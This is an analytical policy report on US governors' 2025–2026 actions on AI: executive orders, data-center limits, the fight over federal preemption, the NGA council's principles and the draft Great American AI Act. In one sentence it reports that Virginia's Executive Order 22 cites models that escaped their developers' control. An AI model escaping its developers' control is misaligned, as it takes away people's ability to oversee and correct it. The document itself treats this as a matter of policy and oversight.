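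On 1 December Newsom said he would issue another order the following week so that agencies could prepare for these laws before they pass (Wolffe 2026, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*). Preparation may save months, but the laws won't bind developers until the legislature passes them. Newsom leaves office in January, so the decisions will probably fall to his successor, Xavier Becerra, who has promised to move quickly on standards, verification and shutdown powers.

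Newsom also changed his position on AI at work. In 2025 he vetoed a bill to restrict automated firing, saying it was too broad. On 30 September 2026 he signed a package that bars employers from relying only on AI to discipline or fire someone and requires them to disclose when AI causes a mass layoff, according to the Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026). Other bills he signed that day require companies that sell synthetic genes to verify their customers, and ban the removal of digital watermarks.

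Oregon Governor Tina Kotek signed an order on 23 September covering frontier models that the executive branch buys and uses (Porter, 2026, *Gov. Tina Kotek orders new AI safety standards for Oregon state agencies*). The state's chief information officer must write standards for outside safety reviews and assess whether a kill switch is viable. *Oregon executive order advances AI safety, oversight* (Whole Community News, 2026) reports that the officer has 90 days to propose how to carry this out, so the deadline is 22 December. The standards would have much more force if several large states adopted the same ones.

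Illinois Governor Pritzker's order of 22 September set up an AI Cabinet of outside experts and agency leaders. Its unpaid members will draft proposals through 2027, according to Szalinski (2026), *Pritzker establishes AI cabinet in Illinois amid calls for greater regulation*. Two ideas on its list could be far-reaching. One is strict liability, which would make AI companies pay for harm even if they had been careful. The other would make data centers' tax breaks or permits depend on meeting safety standards, so Illinois could use its control over land and power to influence how companies build AI.

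In Virginia, Governor Abigail Spanberger, a Democrat who succeeded Youngkin in January, created a rapid-response AI task force with a policy unit to support it. Her *Executive Order 22 (2026)* justifies this by citing models that escaped their developers' control, the use of people's data without permission, and the threat to jobs. The order is much more pessimistic about AI than Youngkin's veto was.

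On 22 September, Moore announced a set of AI proposals for Maryland (Wood, 2026, *Moore proposes AI rules to protect Marylanders, wading into national debate*). The order he signed the next day was about data centers rather than AI itself. He later brought other governors into the effort through the NGA's AI council.

### Data centers

Governors have more direct power over data centers than over AI models, because a data center needs land, water, electricity and state permits. Many governors once competed for data centers. Maryland Governor Wes Moore wanted to "supercharge" the industry, and in 2024 he signed a law that made it easier to approve backup generators for data centers (Willis and Wintrode, 2026). *Moore wanted to 'supercharge' Maryland data centers. Now he's changing course* describes him as caught between labor unions that support construction and environmental and community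 groups that want more regulation.

Maryland Governor Moore's September 2026 order creates a standard review process for data centers, a task force and a public dashboard (CBS News, *Moore signs executive order establishing Maryland's data center policy*). State agencies will judge new projects by principles that include limits on water use, greenhouse gases and stormwater pollution (Chesapeake Bay Foundation, 2026, *Governor Moore Issues Executive Order on Data Centers*). Moore also wants to repeal the sales tax exemption that Maryland gave data centers in 2020 (Ramirez, 2026, *Maryland governor signs executive order establishing new framework for data center development*), but only the legislature can do that. He did not pause new data center development (Willis and Wintrode, 2026, *Facing data center backlash, Moore lays out a plan*).

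Virginia has the world's largest concentration of data centers. Spanberger's order calls for them to pay their full share of the cost of the power plants and power lines they need, and gives the state's energy office 120 days to publish a toolkit for local governments. The toolkit will include model questions about a project's electricity, water and noise, which could help a small county negotiate with a large company. Shapiro also issued a data center order in Pennsylvania. Hochul went furthest. In July 2026, she signed a one-year moratorium on the largest data centers, and Route Fifty called it the first in the nation.

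Republican governors have acted too. ABC News counts Cox and Abbott among the governors "cracking down on data center development". Abbott had already signed a Texas law in 2025 that makes very large electricity users contribute to the cost of connecting them to the grid and lets the grid operator cut power to new large users in an emergency. These governors are at odds with President Trump, the leader of their party, who still promotes data centers. Governors of either party probably find data centers harder to ignore because residents can see them and blame them for their electricity bills.

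### What divides governors

Governors' choices on AI before autumn 2026 did not follow party lines closely. Newsom, Polis and Lamont, all Democrats, resisted major bills from legislatures their own party controlled. Their reasons were similar to those of Youngkin, a Republican. Republicans Lee, Cox and Abbott signed AI laws, and DeSantis asked for stricter ones than Florida's Republican House would pass.

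The cost to companies explains more of the governors' decisions. Governors of both parties accepted rules requiring companies to disclose information or avoid a specific harm, but resisted rules requiring them to assess every high-risk system in advance. The type of risk matters too. Few people defend an AI that imitates a singer without permission or encourages a teenager to harm himself, whereas bias in hiring is harder to see and catastrophic risk was, until recently, mostly a prediction.

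Local industry can give a state reasons both to regulate AI and to hold back. Tennessee protected voices partly because Nashville has a large music business. California is home to 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies, according to Newsom's September order, so its governor has a strong reason not to drive them away. Their presence also makes a California law hard for them to avoid, and so more useful than the same law in Colorado.

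Party has become a better guide to how governors act on frontier models. The governors who signed the laws in California, New York and Illinois are Democrats, as are all five who acted on AI in September 2026. Trump has called fears about AI a "hoax", so a Republican governor who supported similar rules would have to contradict him about whether AI is dangerous. A governor can limit a data center without doing that, by objecting to the electricity costs while still welcoming the technology.

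## Where does the NGA stand on federal preemption of state AI laws?

The NGA accepts that the federal government should deal with the national risks of building AI, but it wants states to keep their power over how people use the technology. It has asked Congress to be careful about overriding state laws. It set out this position on 22 November 2026, in principles written by a council of governors. In 2025, when Congress came close to blocking state AI laws, many governors and several associations of state officials publicly took sides, but the NGA does not appear to have done so.

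### The 2025 moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. According to *State AI Regulation Survived a Federal Ban* (Kohler, 2025), the bill exempted only laws that weren't specific to AI and laws meant to speed up AI adoption. A state could still have prosecuted someone who used a chatbot to commit fraud, but it could not have required the chatbot's owner to tell customers they were talking to a machine.

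Republicans were using reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill with a simple majority. Under the Senate's Byrd Rule, such a bill can't include provisions that aren't mainly about the budget. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas therefore turned the ban into a condition on federal money, as Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now* explains. States that wanted certain broadband funds would have to pause their AI laws.

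Senators disagreed about how much money this put at risk. Cruz said the condition applied only to states that took a share of a new $500 million fund, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Scraps AI Moratorium*. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* reports that Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that it threatened the entire $42 billion federal broadband program. On 27 June the Senate parliamentarian allowed the provision as long as the condition covered only the $500 million. That fund averages about $10 million per state, which a governor could turn down much more easily than a share of $42 billion.

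Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee negotiated a five-year version of the moratorium with more exemptions, then abandoned it. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina opposed. Senators were more divided than the vote suggests, since Cruz voted to remove his own provision once the deal had collapsed.

### Where governors stood in 2025

On 27 June, 17 Republican governors asked congressional leaders to drop the moratorium. Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas led the effort, according to Axios. The governors praised the rest of the bill and shared Trump's goal of "American AI dominance". They objected that Congress would block existing protections for ten years while people waited for federal rules that nobody had written. They cited Arkansas's ban on sexually explicit AI images of real people and Utah's requirement that businesses disclose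 their use of AI.

Jared Polis of Colorado, the Democrat who chaired the NGA at the time, supported the moratorium, which was a Republican proposal. His office told the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, that he supported preempting state law "for several years" so that Congress could write national consumer protections. He took this position as governor of Colorado. Kevin Stitt of Oklahoma, the NGA's vice chair and next chair, signed the Republican letter against the moratorium.

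Other associations were less divided. In a letter dated 26 June and published by NASCIO (2025), six groups representing state and local officials opposed the moratorium and tying it to federal funds, and asked Congress to reject future attempts to preempt state AI policy. The signers included the Council of State Governments and groups for counties, cities and mayors, but not the NGA. Forty state attorneys general had already objected in May, according to Kelley Drye's *State AGs Push Back Again Against Proposed State Law AI Ban*, and legislators from all 50 states also opposed the proposal.

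### Pressure from the White House

Kohler thought the moratorium's failure might deter Congress from trying again soon, but the White House returned to the idea within weeks. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called on federal agencies to consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" when awarding money, and to limit awards where state rules might make the funding less effective. Route Fifty's *Trump's AI Action Plan targets states with 'burdensome' regulations* (2025) reports that opponents saw this as the moratorium under another name. The plan did not define "burdensome", so a governor deciding whether to sign an AI bill could not reliably tell if it would cost the state money.

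In November, Republicans in Congress considered adding preemption to the annual defense bill. A bipartisan group of 36 attorneys general wrote to oppose it, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban*. On 10 December, Stitt and Wes Moore of Maryland wrote to Congress about the bill for the National Governors Association (2025), but their request concerned the National Guard. Congress passed the bill without preempting state AI laws.

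Trump signed an executive order on state AI laws on 11 December. The text, published as the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gives agencies several jobs:

- The Justice Department must create a task force whose only work is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department must publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws within 90 days.
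- Commerce must also deny states on that list any broadband money not needed for building networks, as far as federal law allows.
- All agencies must consider whether they can withhold discretionary grants from states that enforce such laws.
- The Federal Communications Commission must consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override state ones.
- The Federal Trade Commission must explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that make AI models alter truthful answers.

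The order also directed White House advisers to draft a preemption bill for Congress. It singled out Colorado's discrimination law as an example of what was wrong with state regulation.

The Justice Department set up its task force in January 2026, and the White House sent Congress its proposals in March. The other agencies' progress is less clear. The Commerce Department's list was due by 11 March. The broadband penalty applies only to states on that list, and the communications commission's deadline doesn't start until Commerce publishes it.

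### How governors responded

The NGA did not join the five state and local associations that issued NASCIO's *Joint Statement on the Presidential Executive Order* (2025) on 19 December. The associations warned that the order created uncertainty about federal funding and could lead to expensive lawsuits. They asked Trump to form a working group with state and local governments instead.

Governors responded individually. Ron DeSantis of Florida, a Republican, argued that an executive order cannot preempt state legislation, though Congress could. Gavin Newsom of California accused Trump and his AI adviser, David Sacks, of "running a con". Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act, her state's frontier-model law, the week after the order.

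At a governors' summit in Washington, Utah Governor Spencer Cox supported Trump's wish to free American AI companies but defended state safety laws, especially those that protect minors, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Republican governor asserts states' right to legislate AI* (2026). Kiowa County Press' *States must act* reports that he had already announced plans for rules on AI companions and deepfakes. The response to the order was largely partisan, according to GovTech, but some Republican governors, including Cox and DeSantis, were willing to defend state laws against a president from their own party.

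The White House's March 2026 framework was more specific about which powers states could keep. The National Governors Association summarized it for governors without endorsing or opposing it. Under the framework, Congress would stop states from regulating AI development, from unduly burdening lawful uses of AI, and from punishing developers when other people use their models to break the law. States would keep general laws against fraud and laws that protect children and consumers. They would also keep control over where companies build data centers and how state agencies use AI.

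Under the limit on "unduly" burdening lawful uses, a company could argue that almost any rule on hiring software is an undue burden, and courts would have to decide how much regulation is too much.

### The governors' AI council and its principles

On 1 October 2026, Moore, by then the NGA's chair, announced that he and the vice chair, Mike Braun of Indiana, were forming a bipartisan group of governors on AI. That week Trump and technology executives had signed a voluntary accord that included internal and outside reviews. Moore called their meeting a "billionaire boys club" and said governors could not "just sit on our hands" while the federal government failed to act, according to ABC News. A week earlier, 23 states had asked Congress to regulate AI (ABC News, *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI*, 2026).

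The group became the Governors Council to Secure American AI Dominance. Its leaders are two Democrats, Josh Stein of North Carolina and Moore, and two Republicans, Cox and Braun. Its name includes a phrase Trump often uses about AI, which probably makes it easier for Republican governors to join.

The National Governors Association published the council's principles on 22 November. They are meant to make state rules more consistent and to inform the incoming Congress as it writes a national framework. Stanciuc (2026), in *'Humans must stay in control'*, gives the fullest account of them:

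- The federal government should address national and international risks that arise as companies develop AI.
- States should stay free to protect people and to govern how people and organizations use AI, within the states' own responsibilities.
- Developers of advanced models should undergo independent safety reviews and report serious security breaches and safety incidents.
- Workers whose jobs AI disrupts should get help.
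- Policies should support innovation as well as protect the public, with safeguards that match credible risks and regular reviews as the technology changes.
- Federal and state rules should not duplicate or contradict each other, favor large companies, or keep small ones out of the market.

*Governors Admit They Don't Understand AI* (Charles, 2026) reports that the document also gives the federal government the lead on national security, infrastructure and international cooperation. Governors will judge any attempt at preemption against the NGA's Principles of Federalism, under which federal law is generally a minimum that states may exceed.

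The support for independent safety reviews from Braun and Cox, both Republicans, is the most surprising part, because only Democratic governors had signed frontier-model laws. The two may find such reviews easier to support as a federal duty than as a state bill they would have to sign. The principles do not commit either of them to enacting a frontier-model law.

The principles also have less authority than the NGA's ordinary policy, because the council began and finished its work between the association's regular meetings. The full membership's first chance to adopt them in the usual way is the winter meeting in February 2027. Until then, it is safest to say that the NGA published them and four governors led the work.

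### An example: the Great American AI Act

The draft Great American AI Act is a useful test because it divides power in almost the same way as the governors' council. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released it on 4 June 2026. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026) describes a 269-page draft meant to gather comment before its sponsors introduced a bill. It would create a federal framework for AI and block state laws on model development for three years, but states could still regulate how people use AI.

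The table sorts four state laws by that line. It uses Colorado's original 2024 law, which the state has since weakened, because that version covered both developers and the businesses that use their systems.

| State law | Main subject | Likely result under the draft act | Result under the NGA principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Safety disclosures by frontier-model developers | Blocked for three years | Mostly a federal matter, but California may have a claim to keep stricter rules |
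| RAISE Act, New York | Safety disclosures by frontier-model developers | Blocked for three years | Same as SB 53 |
| Colorado's 2024 act | Discrimination by AI in decisions about jobs, housing and other services | Rules for employers and landlords survive; rules for developers may not | States keep the rules on use; the rules for developers are unclear |
| SB 243, California | Safety of companion chatbots | Probably survives | States keep it, since it protects children and other users |

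SB 53 and the RAISE Act show a conflict within the principles. Suppose Congress set a national deadline of 15 days for reporting safety incidents, longer than New York's 72 hours. The council wants the federal government to handle national risks and wants to avoid duplicate rules, which suggests New York should drop its deadline. But under the Principles of Federalism, New York could keep it.

The exception for cases where "the national interest is at risk" doesn't settle this. Supporters of the draft could say that a model capable of helping someone build a biological weapon is such a case, but New York could reply that a shorter deadline makes the country safer.

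Colorado's law shows how hard it can be to separate development from use. An employer has to tell applicants that it uses a hiring model, which is clearly a rule about use. But the software company might have to test the model for bias before selling it, which affects how the company builds the model even though the harm happens only when an employer uses it.

SB 243 looks easier to classify, but it can raise the same problem because a chatbot operator could follow the required protocol for suicidal users by adding a separate filter or by retraining the model. If a federal court treated every rule that might require retraining as a rule on development, states would lose much of the power to regulate use that the council wants to protect.

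The three-year limit makes the draft less threatening to states than the 2025 moratorium. But a federal law passed soon after the RAISE Act takes effect in January could still block the act for most of its first three years. States could enforce their laws again after three years unless Congress extended the period.

A safety group also considered the draft too weak on the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that in July, members of both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act, a separate bill that takes the audits and transparency reports for frontier developers from the draft.

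By mid-September, House committees had approved 11 AI bills, but none had reached the floor (Saxena, 2026). Obernolte said on 22 November that Congress could still pass the package before the end of the year. Charles reports that major parts of it still awaited House action. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January must be reintroduced in the next one. WLF (2026), a legal foundation that favors free markets, argues that preemption will need a bipartisan compromise, which would give governors of both parties some influence over the terms.

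### Should there be one national rule?

Supporters of preemption argue that different state laws make compliance expensive, especially for startups. The Reason Foundation cites an estimate that a California rule on automated decisions would cost each affected company about $20,000 in its first year. That is a small expense for a large company, but many such laws could strain a startup's budget. Complying with similar rules in all 50 states would probably cost much less than 50 times as much, though, because companies can reuse their work when states copy one another, as New York did with much of California's SB 53.

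Another argument for preemption is that states should not regulate business beyond their borders. This is most convincing for rules on development, because a company usually trains a model once and sells it everywhere, so California's rules can affect customers in Texas. But an employer in Colorado can follow Colorado's hiring rules without changing anything in Texas. This difference is a good reason to have the federal government regulate how AI is developed and the states regulate how it is used. The argument is weaker as a constitutional claim, because in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork even though producers in other states bore most of its costs.

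Trump's order also presents preemption as necessary to beat foreign rivals. The 17 Republican governors agreed that competition with China mattered but wrote that America "should not sacrifice the health, safety, and prosperity of its people". They saw their own laws as a way to curb AI's worst effects while encouraging its growth. Kohler similarly found that states had generally shown restraint because they wanted to attract investment. Competition with China is a better argument for light rules than for national ones, because a strict federal law could slow American companies more than several mild state laws would.

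The governors' best reply to all three arguments is that Congress has repeatedly tried to block state laws before agreeing on anything to replace them. This reply worked well against the moratorium but is weaker against the Great American AI Act, which would set federal rules. Governors who oppose that bill therefore need to explain why those rules are inadequate or why states should be able to add to them.

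Charles raises a different objection, that governors want a say in regulating something they admit they don't understand. His article quotes a social media post reporting that the council's four leaders do not think government understands AI well enough to regulate it. If the post is accurate, their doubt is about government in general, so it applies to Congress as much as to the states. It is a good reason to avoid detailed rules on how companies design models, but a poor reason to reject independent reviews and incident reports, which would give officials information they currently lack.
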